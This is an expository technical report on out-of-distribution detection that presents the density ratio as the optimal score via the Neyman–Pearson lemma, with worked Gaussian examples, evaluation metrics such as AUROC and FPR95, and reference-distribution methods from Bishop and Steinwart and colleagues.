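# Density-ratio tests as the optimal score for out-of-distribution detection

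## The detection problem and how a score is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input came from the distribution that supplied a system's training data or from some other source. For example, an image classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number. It will still output one of the ten, and can give that answer a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%. The same problem arises when a diagnostic system is given a case of a disease that was absent from its training data, or when a sensor fails.

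The house-number case is a standard test. The objects come from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. The house numbers come from SVHN, whose images are the same size. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on the objects and scored each image by the probability of its top class, treating a higher probability as a sign that the image was normal. The classifier labelled 95.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. But with a cut-off that let 95% of the object photographs pass, 47.87% of the house numbers passed too. A person could tell the two sets apart at a glance, so the best possible detector would do far better.

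### Two distributions and their mixture

Write p for the probability density of normal inputs, the ones the designers had in mind. The literature calls these inputs in-distribution. Write q for the density of the outliers, and π for the share of outliers among the inputs that the system meets in use. The density of everything it meets is then the mixture

m = (1−π)p + πq.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the problem as deciding which of two distributions produced each test image, when the images come from a mixture of both.

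The boundary of p is partly the designer's choice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for detectors, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as normal for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because the label still applies. A designer who wants a warning about blurred photographs would exclude them from p, and the mathematics would be the same.

A density is a curve, and the area under it over some range is the probability of landing in that range. The height of the curve is not a probability. The standard bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has height 0.399 at zero, but the probability of hitting exactly zero is 0. The probability of landing within 0.05 of zero is about 0.1 × 0.399, or 4%. The height can also exceed 1. A bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 reaches 3.99 at its peak, and its total area is still 1.

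The value of a density also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres divides a one-dimensional density by 100, because the same probability is spread over 100 times as many units. The effect is much larger for images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so storing them on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density at every image by 255 to the power 3,072, a number more than 7,000 digits long, even though the images are the same. The density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) doesn't change, because the same factor divides both q(x) and p(x).

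### Two examples small enough to check

Two pairs of Gaussian distributions are enough to test most claims about detection with a pocket calculator. In both pairs, each input is a single number and the in-distribution inputs follow p = N(0,1).

In the shifted example, the outliers follow q = N(2,1), which is the density of the normal inputs moved two units to the right. Half of the outliers lie above 2, where only 2.3% of the normal inputs lie. If one input in ten is an outlier, the mixture density at x = 2 is 0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.088.

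In the nested example, q = N(0, 0.5²). The outliers have the same centre as the normal inputs and half the spread, so they fall where p is highest. A gauge that sticks near its average reading would produce data like this. About 95% of the outliers fall within 0.98 of zero, but so do 67% of the normal inputs, and a single outlier looks ordinary.

Neither pair would satisfy the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose. They call a distribution out-of-distribution only if practically all of its mass lies in a region where the distribution of normal data has practically none. A perfect detector then exists in principle. House numbers and photographs of trucks probably come close to this, in which case the 47.87% would be due to the score. The bell curves overlap, so every detector for them makes mistakes, which makes them useful for asking how few mistakes are possible.

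### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

Nearly every detector consists of a score s(x), which assigns a number to each input, and a threshold t. The detector flags x as an outlier when s(x) is at least t. The score may come from a neural network, a fitted density or a rule of thumb. High scores indicate outliers in the rest of this report, although about half the literature uses the opposite convention.

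Each threshold gives a false alarm rate and a detection rate. The false alarm rate is the fraction of normal inputs that the detector flags, or the area under p over the flagged region. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the fraction of outliers that it flags, or the area under q over the same region. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A crude score for the shifted example is the distance from zero, s(x) = |x|. It requires no knowledge of q, and it wastes effort on the far left, where there are hardly any outliers. Four thresholds give these rates:

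| Flag x when \|x\| is at least | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 67.1% | 95.0% |
| 1.00 | 31.7% | 84.3% |
| 1.96 | 5.0% | 51.6% |
| 3.00 | 0.3% | 15.9% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random normal input, with ties counting one half. This holds because each small step in the false alarm rate corresponds to the normal inputs whose scores lie at the current threshold, and the height of the curve there is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than they do. The area averages this probability over all normal inputs. A score that ignores the input gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score gets 1. If the AUROC is below 0.5, the score tends to rank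 normal inputs above outliers, and changing its sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The distance score gets 0.855 on the shifted example.

The other common figure, FPR95, is the fraction of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. It corresponds to one point on the curve. For the distance score, the threshold is 1.96 and FPR95 is 100 − 51.6 = 48.4%.

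A detector can look good by AUROC and much worse by FPR95. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists three published AUROCs close to that threshold (89.9%, 90.6% and 91.8%) for the object classifier against house numbers, with the winning-class probability as the score. The 47.87% at the start of this section is an FPR95 for the same kind of score on the same pair of datasets. The networks differ, so these figures do not describe one detector, but the distance score also has a respectable AUROC and an FPR95 near one half. FPR95 matters more to anyone who has to run a detector at a low false alarm rate.

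Accuracy, the fraction of correct decisions, is a poor measure of a detector when outliers are rare. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as their reason for reporting AUROC.

None of these measures depends on the share π, because each rate is computed on only one of the two distributions. The measures therefore carry over between settings with different π, but they don't show what fraction of flags are correct. Suppose the distance detector runs on the shifted example with a threshold of 1.96, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers. It catches about 52 outliers and raises about 495 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. With equal numbers of outliers and normal inputs, 91% of flags would be correct, at the same AUROC and FPR95.

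Some papers therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the share of outliers in the test set. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses one outlier for every five normal inputs in all its experiments, so its AUPRs are not comparable with those from test sets with a different share.

### Which class is "positive"

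Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "true positive" instead of "false alarm" and "detection", and they differ on which class is positive.

Liang and colleagues treat normal images as positives, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of normal images pass. This is the FPR95 defined above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat outliers as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. On the shifted example with the distance score, FPR95 is 48.4% under the Liang definition and 67.1% under the Hendrycks definition, as shown in the top row of the table. Both definitions are valid, but their values are not directly comparable.

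The convention for which class counts as positive has changed even within one project. The first version of the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated normal samples as positive, while version 1.5, a year later, treats outliers as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks on medical images, mixes the two conventions by calling outliers positive but setting the threshold where 95% of the normal data is correctly classified. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the figure as the proportion of outliers mistaken for normal inputs, as Liang and colleagues do.

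From here on, outliers are the thing to detect, and a false alarm is a normal input flagged as an outlier. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal when 95% of normal inputs are accepted. When outliers are treated as the positive class, this is the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

Swapping the positive class and changing the sign of the score does not change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, because the comparison between an outlier and a normal input stays the same. It can change AUPR. Their detector for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes had an AUROC of 95% either way, but its AUPR was 89% with normal images as positive and 97% with outliers as positive.

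### Only the order matters

Replacing the score |x| with x² changes the scores but not the order of the inputs. If the threshold is also squared, from 1.96 to about 3.84, the detector flags the same inputs as before, so both error rates stay the same.

Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of normal and outlier distributions. Their Theorem 1 shows that two scores are equivalent if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. The "if" direction holds because a strictly increasing function φ preserves which of two inputs scores higher and whether they tie, and AUROC depends only on these comparisons.

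To prove the other direction, let the outlier distribution put all its mass on a single input x and the normal distribution all its mass on a single input z. The AUROC is then 1 if x scores higher than z, one half if they tie, and 0 if x scores lower. Two scores with the same AUROC for every such pair of distributions therefore order all inputs the same way, so one is an increasing function of the other. By Lemma 1 of the same paper, equivalent scores also have the same FPR95, and the same false positive rate at any other fixed acceptance rate, because a threshold t on s selects the same inputs as the threshold φ(t) on φ(s).

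Applying a function that is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing to a score can change the AUROC, because it can create ties. For example, suppose the distance detector reports only whether |x| exceeds 1.96, instead of |x| itself. All distances above 1.96 then get one score and all shorter ones get another, and these ties lower the AUROC on the shifted example from 0.855 to 0.733.

Many scores that look different are equivalent because they rank inputs in the same order. For example, the ratio r ranges from zero to infinity, its logarithm over the whole number line, and r/(1+r) from zero to one, but all three give the same detector. A score does not have to be a probability, or be calibrated, to rank inputs perfectly. A transformation does change what a particular threshold means, which matters when choosing one.

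### What the designer knows

How to build a good score depends on what is available about p and q, and there are three cases.

In the easiest case, the designer knows both densities, as in the bell-curve examples. The ratio r is then the best possible score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that AUROC and FPR95 both depend on a score only through its ROC curve, so the ratio is best for both.

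More often the designer has samples of normal inputs and outliers but no formulas for their densities. Paplhám and colleagues describe benchmark detection this way, with both densities unknown and unlabeled examples available from each. In deployment there may be no outlier samples, because nobody can predict which strange inputs will arrive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead used a large collection of other images, chosen not to overlap with the outliers in their tests. The density of such a collection need not resemble q.

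In the hardest case, which is also common, the designer has a set of normal inputs and an unlabeled log of everything the system has received in use. The log contains both normal inputs and outliers, so it is a sample from m, with both q and π unknown.

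## From 1933: why the ratio is the best score when both distributions are known

In 1933, Neyman and Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that when both p and q are known, no detector can outperform a threshold on the density ratio. Their paper concerns hypothesis testing in general. In outlier detection, the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) is that x came from p, and the alternative is that x came from q. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, and accepting a false one is a missed outlier.

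Statisticians already had many tests, but Neyman and Pearson thought that "a happy intuition" had often guided the choice of what to compute. They had proposed a likelihood ratio on intuitive grounds in earlier papers, and now had a proof for the simplest case. Fisher (1932), in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, recommended their new paper to the Royal Society as "a considerable advance".

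The paper begins with a dispute about how to tell whether stars that look close together in the sky form a system or only line up by chance. The usual method was to compute the probability of such a close grouping under chance and infer a system if the probability was small. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought that no test of this kind could be reliable. Neyman and Pearson agreed with him about any single case, because a small probability under chance is not in itself evidence of another cause. Similarly, a low p(x) does not make x a likely outlier, because q(x) may be even lower. Neyman and Pearson instead looked for a rule that would seldom be wrong over many cases, and they judged such a rule by how often it made each of the two errors.

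### The lemma

Let φ(x) be the probability that a detector flags the input x. An ordinary detector has φ(x) = 1 for the inputs it flags and φ(x) = 0 for the rest. The false alarm rate is ∫φp dx and the detection rate is ∫φq dx. The designer sets a limit α on the false alarm rate, such as 5%, and wants the highest detection rate within that limit.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution:

φ\*(x) = 1 if r(x) > t, γ if r(x) = t, and 0 if r(x) < t,

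where the designer chooses t and γ so that the false alarm rate is exactly α. The number γ only matters when many inputs have a ratio of exactly t.

Flagging a narrow strip of inputs around x adds p(x) times the strip's width to the false alarm rate and q(x) times the width to the detection rate. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore the detection gained per unit of false alarms. In the shifted example, where p = N(0,1) and q = N(2,1), take strips of width 0.1 around x = 1 and x = 3. Each contains about 2.4% of the outliers, because the two points are equally far from 2. The strip at 1 also contains about 2.4% of the normal inputs, while the strip at 3 contains only 0.044% of them, so the ratio is 1 at the first point and about 55 at the second. The best policy is to flag the strips with the highest ratio first and stop when the false alarm rate reaches α.

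### The proof

Let φ be any competing detector with a false alarm rate of at most α, and consider the product

(φ\*(x) − φ(x)) (q(x) − t p(x)).

Where q(x) > t p(x), φ\*(x) is 1, so φ(x) cannot be larger and neither factor is negative. Where q(x) < t p(x), φ\*(x) is 0, so neither factor is positive. Where the two sides are equal, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral:

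∫ (φ\* − φ)(q − tp) dx ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and moving the terms with p to the right gives

detection rate of φ\* − detection rate of φ ≥ t × (α − false alarm rate of φ) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because t is not negative and φ stays within the limit. So φ detects at most as many outliers as φ\* does.

This version comes from Mao's lecture notes, *Hypothesis Testing* (2022). Neyman and Pearson instead compared regions. They took the region that the ratio test flags and any other region with the same false alarm rate, and removed their overlap. The two remainders contain equal shares of the normal inputs. The ratio is at least t throughout the first remainder and at most t throughout the second, so the first contains at least as many outliers.

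Neither argument depends on the shape of the distributions or the number of dimensions, so the input can be a single reading or an image of 3,072 numbers. But both assume that the outliers follow q.

The same inequality shows when another test can do equally well. If φ matches the detection rate of φ\*, the integral must be zero. Then, apart from a set of inputs with no volume, φ can differ from φ\* only where r(x) equals t.

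### Randomization at ties

With bell curves, the ratio equals t with probability zero, so γ can take any value. The choice of γ matters when the detector receives coarser data. Suppose the designer in the shifted example sees only a warning lamp that lights when |x| is at least 1.96. The lamp lights for 5% of normal inputs and 51.6% of outliers, so the ratio is 51.6/5 = 10.3 when the lamp is lit and 48.4/95 = 0.51 when it is dark.

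Without randomization, the only possible false alarm rates are 0%, 5% and 100%. To use a budget of 2%, the designer flags a lit lamp with probability γ = 0.4, which detects 20.6% of the outliers. To use a budget of 10%, the designer flags every lit lamp and about one in nineteen dark lamps, chosen at random, which detects 54.1%. On the ROC curve, randomizing adds the straight lines between the points that fixed rules can reach. The area under these lines is 0.733, the same as the two-valued distance score got in the previous section, where ties counted one half.

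Neyman and Pearson found a case where the best region isn't unique, using uniform distributions of equal width. For a single observation, let p be uniform between 0 and 1 and q uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Normal inputs never exceed 1, so flagging everything above 1 catches half of the outliers and causes no false alarms. Between 0.5 and 1 the ratio is 1. If the false-alarm rate can be at most 5%, the designer can also flag any stretch of length 0.05 in this interval, or flag each input in it with probability 0.1. The detection rate is 55% either way.

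Mao's proof that suitable values of t and γ exist also shows how to find them. The threshold t is the value that r exceeds for a fraction α of normal inputs. If ties at t make that fraction fall short of α, γ makes up the difference. Once the designer has the ratio, they need only normal inputs to set the threshold for a given false alarm rate.

### The shifted example solved

For p = N(0,1) and q = N(2,1), the constants in front of the two bell curves cancel and

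log r(x) = x²/2 − (x−2)²/2 = 2x − 2.

The ratio increases with x, so x ranks the inputs in the same order. The best detector flags everything above a cut-off. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is 1.645, where r is 3.63. The detection rate is the probability that a draw from N(2,1) exceeds 1.645, which is 63.9%.

The distance score |x| reaches 51.6% at the same false alarm rate. Half of its budget goes to inputs below −1.96, where it finds about 4 outliers in every 100,000. The ratio does better at each of the four false alarm rates in the earlier table:

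| False alarm rate | Detection rate with \|x\| | Detection rate with r |
|---|---|---|
| 67.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| 31.7% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| 5.0% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| 0.3% | 15.9% | 21.7% |

The ratio's AUROC is the probability that a random outlier is larger than a random normal input. The difference between the two follows a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is 0.921, the area under a standard bell curve below 2/√2 = 1.414. The distance score's AUROC was 0.855. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of outliers missed (the FPR95, in the convention adopted earlier) falls from 48.4% with the distance score to 36.1% with the ratio. No network or further training could lower this share, because the two curves overlap.

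The limit applies to a single input. Neyman and Pearson worked with samples of n observations, for which the best test for a shift compares the average with a cut-off of 1.645/√n. If a designer knows that four successive readings come from the same source, the cut-off for their average is 0.82 and the detection rate rises to 99.1%.

In the same paper, Neyman and Pearson measured how much worse a test can do with an intuitive score than with the ratio. Five observations come from a bell curve with a known mean, and the question is whether its spread is larger than usual. The best score, derived from the ratio, is the average squared distance from the known mean. They suspected that people had often used the sample variance instead, which measures distances from the sample's own average. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a doubled standard deviation, the best test misses 42% of cases and the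 variance test misses 49%. With a tripled standard deviation, the figures are 11% and 17%. The loss is modest here, and a reasonable guess at the score may often come close to the best, but we can't tell how close without the ratio.

### The highest ROC curve

The lemma gives the best detector for one false alarm limit. Changing the limit changes t but not r, so the same score is best at every limit. The ROC curve of r therefore lies on or above that of any other score, which gives r the highest possible area under the curve (AUROC) and the lowest possible FPR95. Zhang and Wischik (2022) draw this conclusion for AUROC in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*.

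For a single known pair p and q, the lemma implies that the density ratio is the best score at every false alarm rate, so the choice of score does not depend on the application.

By the condition for equality in the proof, a score that matches the whole curve must rank inputs in the order of r, though it can rank inputs with equal ratios in any order. A score that reverses the order of r for a noticeable share of inputs falls below the curve somewhere.

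The slope of the curve at threshold t is t, because lowering the threshold slightly flags additional inputs whose ratio is about t, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about t points of detection. In the shifted example, the slope at a false alarm rate of 5% is 3.63. Since t falls as the false alarm rate rises, the curve of the ratio always flattens from left to right. A score whose curve gets steeper somewhere therefore cannot be optimal. A score can have a steadily flattening curve without being optimal, as the distance score does.

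### Costs and the share of outliers

A false alarm limit is one way to state what a designer wants. Another is to put a price on each error. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed outlier, and suppose that the designer also knows π, the share of outliers among the inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given input is an outlier is

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1−π)p(x)) = πr / (πr + 1 − π).

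Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(x) gives the second form. Zhang and Wischik give an equivalent formula and point out that it increases with r, so ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by the ratio, whatever π is. The probabilities depend on π, and a later section discusses their values.

Write P for this probability. Flagging the input costs (1−P)c_FA on average, and accepting it costs P c_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when P c_miss is at least (1−P)c_FA. Both sides have the denominator πr + 1 − π, and cancelling it leaves

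r(x) ≥ (1−π)c_FA / (π c_miss).

Neither the share of outliers nor the costs affect the score. They only move the threshold.

Suppose one input in ten is an outlier in the shifted example. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 9, which corresponds to x = 2.10. The detector then raises false alarms on 1.8% of normal inputs and catches 46% of outliers. If a missed outlier is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1, which corresponds to x = 1, and the detector raises false alarms on 15.9% of normal inputs and catches 84.1% of outliers. Counting each false alarm as one unit of loss, the total loss over 10,000 inputs is about 2,860. Keeping the cut-off at x = 2.10 would give a loss of about 5,000, and flagging everything or nothing would give 9,000.

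In the nested example, where q = N(0, 0.5²), the ratio is 2 exp(−1.5x²), which peaks at 2 when x = 0. If one input in ten is an outlier and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 9. The ratio never reaches it, so the best policy is to flag nothing, even though the ratio is the best score for this pair. If missing an outlier is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everything within 0.68 of zero, which includes half of the normal inputs and 83% of the outliers.

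Paplhám and colleagues state the cost version without π. They assign a cost c₁ to the false alarm rate and c₂ to the rate of missed outliers, which gives a threshold of c₁/c₂ on the ratio. This matches the formula above when c₁ = (1−π)c_FA and c₂ = πc_miss.

Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator to balance the two kinds of error, because they did not think mathematics could settle how much each one matters. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict someone. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous a released criminal would be. They were also wary of building prior probabilities into a test, because people can seldom put exact numbers on them.

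### The ratio ignores the classifier's task

The ratio contains only the densities of the inputs, so, as Paplhám and colleagues stress, it does not depend on the labels or the loss of the classifier that the detector protects. If one network sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and another only separates animals from vehicles, the best score for detecting house numbers is the same for both, as long as p and q are the same.

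Many detectors instead use the classifier's own uncertainty, which measures something different from the density ratio. A classifier may be unsure of a normal photograph because people disagree about what it shows. It may also be unsure because it has seen too little data, but that uncertainty disappears as the training set grows, while the density ratio stays the same.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty by how well they detected outliers, and again by how well they identified inputs with high regret, which is the part of a predictor's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. On CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the outliers resembled the normal images and 0.04 when they did not (1 would mean identical rankings). The rankings agreed more on photographs of faces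 with several guesses of each person's age, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. Still, a high AUROC on outliers is weak evidence that a method can identify where its predictions are wrong.

The independence from the task has a limit, which Paplhám and colleagues also note. The best score changes if the designer judges detection and classification together. Take a system that can decline to answer, and suppose that a wrong label on a normal input costs c_err. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier mislabels x if x is normal. Accepting x now carries two risks, and comparing the costs as before shows that the system should decline when

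π c_miss r(x) / (1−π) + c_err e(x) ≥ c_FA.

The best score is then a weighted sum of the ratio and the error probability e(x), with weights that depend on π and the costs. When e(x) = 0, it reduces to the earlier rule. The ratio alone is unlikely to be enough for a designer who wants to avoid every kind of wrong answer.

### When q is only known to lie in a family

So far we have assumed that the designer knows q exactly. More realistically, the designer might know only that q belongs to some family of distributions. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it fixes one distribution and composite if it allows several.

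Sometimes one detector is the best even when the outlier distribution is not fully known. Suppose the outliers follow N(μ,1) for some unknown μ > 0. Then log r(x) = μx − μ²/2, which increases with x for every such μ. The detector that flags x above 1.645 has a false alarm rate of 5% and is the best detector at that rate for every μ > 0, so it is called uniformly most powerful. Mao's general condition for one-sided tests of this kind is that a single quantity, here x, must order the inputs as the ratio does for every member of the family.

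This no longer holds if the shift can go either way. Suppose the outliers follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). Flagging x above 1.645 catches 63.9% of outliers on the right and about one in 8,000 on the left. Neyman and Pearson observed that no single region is best in this situation, and *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (Song, Dulek and Gezici, 2025) uses the two-sided normal mean as an example of the same failure. No single detector is best for both running examples either. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detector for the shifted outliers catches 0.05% of the nested ones. The best detector for the nested outliers, which flags inputs within 0.063 of zero, catches 0.7% of the shifted ones.

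One solution is to assign a prior probability to each member of the family and maximize the average detection rate under that prior. Let q̄ be the average of the outlier densities, weighted by the prior. The average detection rate of a detector φ is ∫φq̄ dx, which is the original objective with q̄ in place of q, so the lemma gives q̄(x)/p(x) as the best score. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) calls this the weighted average power criterion.

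With equal weights on the two shifts, the score is

q̄(x)/p(x) = (e^(2x−2) + e^(−2x−2)) / 2,

which increases with |x|. The distance score, which was crude when all outliers were on the right, is now the best possible. It catches 51.6% of outliers on either side, against an average of 32% for the one-sided detector.

Suppose the right-hand shift has a weight of 90%. The best detector flags x above 1.67 or below −2.77, and it catches 62.8% of outliers on the right and 22% of those on the left. Its detection rate on the right is about one percentage point lower than the one-sided detector's. Giving a small weight to a neglected possibility can therefore improve detection there with little loss elsewhere.

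Without a prior, the designer can maximize the detection rate for the worst member of the family. Song and colleagues describe the solution as a ratio test against a least favorable distribution, which is the mixture of family members that is hardest to detect. In the two-sided example, this mixture has equal weights. No detector with a 5% false alarm rate averages more than 51.6% detection over the two shifts, so none can exceed 51.6% on both. The distance score reaches 51.6% on both, so it is also the best detector in the worst case. A mixture with weights of 90% and 10% is easier to detect, with a best weighted average of 58.7%. Optimizing for the worst case can greatly lower detection of likely outliers to protect against unlikely ones. Song and colleagues also describe a compromise that maximizes the average detection rate while keeping the minimum above a set level.

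A third method estimates the unknown part of q from the input itself. For each x, the designer picks the member of the family that gives x the highest density and puts that density in the ratio. For a shift μ of any size in either direction, the best fit is μ = x and the score is exp(x²/2), which is the distance score again. Song and colleagues note that this generalized likelihood ratio test is easy to build but is not guaranteed in general to be optimal for a finite number of observations. Neyman and Pearson had already treated the regions it produces as a compromise, without the unique status of a best region.

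The distribution of normal data can be uncertain too. Song and colleagues show that if the false alarm limit must hold for every candidate p, the best test replaces p with a least favorable mixture of the candidates. Finding that mixture can be computationally hard.

All these methods need a family of outlier distributions that excludes those very close to p. If the family includes tiny shifts, the worst-case detection rate is at best barely above the false alarm rate. For example, the distance detector with a false alarm rate of 5% detects only 5.1% of outliers from N(0.1, 1). If q can be any distribution, then for any fixed region that a detector flags, some q lies entirely outside it and is never detected. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random guarantees a detection rate of 5%, and no detector with that false alarm rate can guarantee more, because q might equal p.

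Learning from samples still requires assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that whether one algorithm can detect outliers from many different distributions depends on which distributions are allowed. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives positive results under such restrictions, for example when a fixed minimum distance separates the normal inputs from the outliers.

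## 1994 to 2005: a fixed reference distribution in place of the outliers

The Neyman–Pearson test requires the outlier density q, which is unknown in most applications. An engineer can record months of normal vibration from a jet engine but has no data from faults that haven't happened yet. The work in this section replaces q with a density that the designer picks in advance.

### A constant density

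Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addressed the difficulty of showing that neural networks in industry would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop considered inputs unlike the training data an important source of errors, and he tested a procedure for measuring novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. According to Zhang and Wischik, he treated detection as a choice between p and an outlier density, and suggested a constant for the latter. The constant reflects the idea that outliers could turn up anywhere in a large region.

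If q(x) = c throughout the region, the ratio is r(x) = c/p(x), so

r(x) ≥ t exactly when p(x) ≤ c/t.

Flagging low-density inputs is therefore the ratio test against evenly spread outliers. By the lemma, no detector does better against such outliers at any false alarm rate. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also shows this. The value of c does not affect the ranking, and a designer can set the threshold without it, for example at the density that 95% of normal inputs exceed. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) mentions this option in describing Bishop's approach.

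A similar idea appeared in fault monitoring at about the same time. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) combined a density model of the inputs with Bayes' rule and a prior guess at how often data of unknown origin would occur.

To see how much the constant costs when it is wrong, take p = N(0,1) and spread the imagined outliers evenly from −5 to 5, so that c = 0.1. Flagging low density then means flagging large |x|, which is the distance score from the first section. At a false alarm rate of 5%, its cut-off is 1.96, and it does as follows against three kinds of outlier:

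| Actual outliers | Detection rate when flagging low p | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Shifted, N(2,1) | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Nested, N(0, 0.5²) | 0.009% | 10.0% |

Replacing the outlier density with a constant lowers detection by 12 points on the shifted outliers, which is tolerable for a score that uses no information about them. On the nested outliers, the score is much worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.295. These outliers lie where p is high, so the score ranks them as more normal than the normal inputs. Image models had the same problem from 2018 on. It is also easy to assume that outliers are uniform without noticing. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most detectors that score an input by its distance from the training data are in effect estimating p, which amounts to making this assumption.

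A threshold on p can be the best detector even when the outliers aren't exactly uniform. Järve and colleagues derive the condition that the ratio must depend on x only through p(x) and fall as p(x) rises. Outliers from N(0, 2²) meet this condition, because their ratio is 0.5 exp(3x²/8), which grows with |x|.

Whether a density is constant also depends on the scale on which the designer records the input. Suppose a sensor reading z is positive and its logarithm follows N(0,1). On the logarithmic scale, z = 1 has density 0.399 and z = 0.135 has density 0.054, so the lower reading looks more unusual. On the original scale, both have density 0.399. Thresholding the density therefore gives a different detector on each scale, and each detector is optimal for outliers that are uniform on its own scale.

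Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of scale always makes the outliers uniform. This is easy when the input is a single number, but the designer must know q to construct the scale. In the shifted example, the designer replaces x with u, the fraction of outliers below x. The outliers are then uniform between 0 and 1, and the density of the normal inputs at u is p(x)/q(x), so a threshold on this density is the ratio test.

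### Density relative to a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the choice of a stand-in explicit. They started from the common idea that anomalies are not concentrated, and asked what the concentration is measured against. Their answer is a reference distribution μ, which the user chooses. (In the previous section μ was the size of a shift.) If μ has density μ(x), the density of the normal data relative to it is

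h(x) = p(x)/μ(x).

The user also chooses a level ρ > 0, and x counts as an anomaly when h(x) ≤ ρ. Since h(x) is the reciprocal of μ(x)/p(x), this is the ratio test with μ in place of q and a threshold of 1/ρ. Bishop's rule is the case where μ is uniform. Like any density ratio, h does not depend on the scale, so the sensor problem disappears once the user fixes μ.

The set where h exceeds ρ is called the ρ-level set. Statisticians had been estimating level sets for years, for clustering among other things. Detectors usually fit a density to the data and thresholded it. Steinwart and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier can find the set directly.

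### The level set as a classification boundary

Build an artificial classification problem in which each example comes from the normal data with probability s, and then gets the label +1. Otherwise it is a random draw from μ and gets the label −1. As in the previous section, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example at x has the label +1:

s p(x) / (s p(x) + (1−s) μ(x)) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

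This is Proposition 2 of the paper. The best classifier predicts +1 when the probability of +1 exceeds 1/2, which happens when s h(x) > 1 − s, or h(x) > (1−s)/s. Setting s = 1/(1+ρ) makes the right-hand side equal to ρ, so the classification boundary is the edge of the ρ-level set (Corollary 3).

Take p = N(0,1) again, with μ uniform from −5 to 5, so that h(x) = 10p(x). For the level ρ = 0.25, the weight on the data is s = 1/1.25 = 0.8. At x = 1, h is 2.42 and the probability of the label +1 is 1.94/(1.94 + 0.2) = 0.91. At x = 3, h is 0.044 and the probability is 0.15. It equals 1/2 at |x| = 2.35, where h = 0.25. Other levels move the boundary:

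| Level ρ | Weight s on the data | Flag x when \|x\| is at least | Normal inputs flagged | Reference samples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 9.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.35 | 1.9% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.96 | 0.3% | 59.2% |

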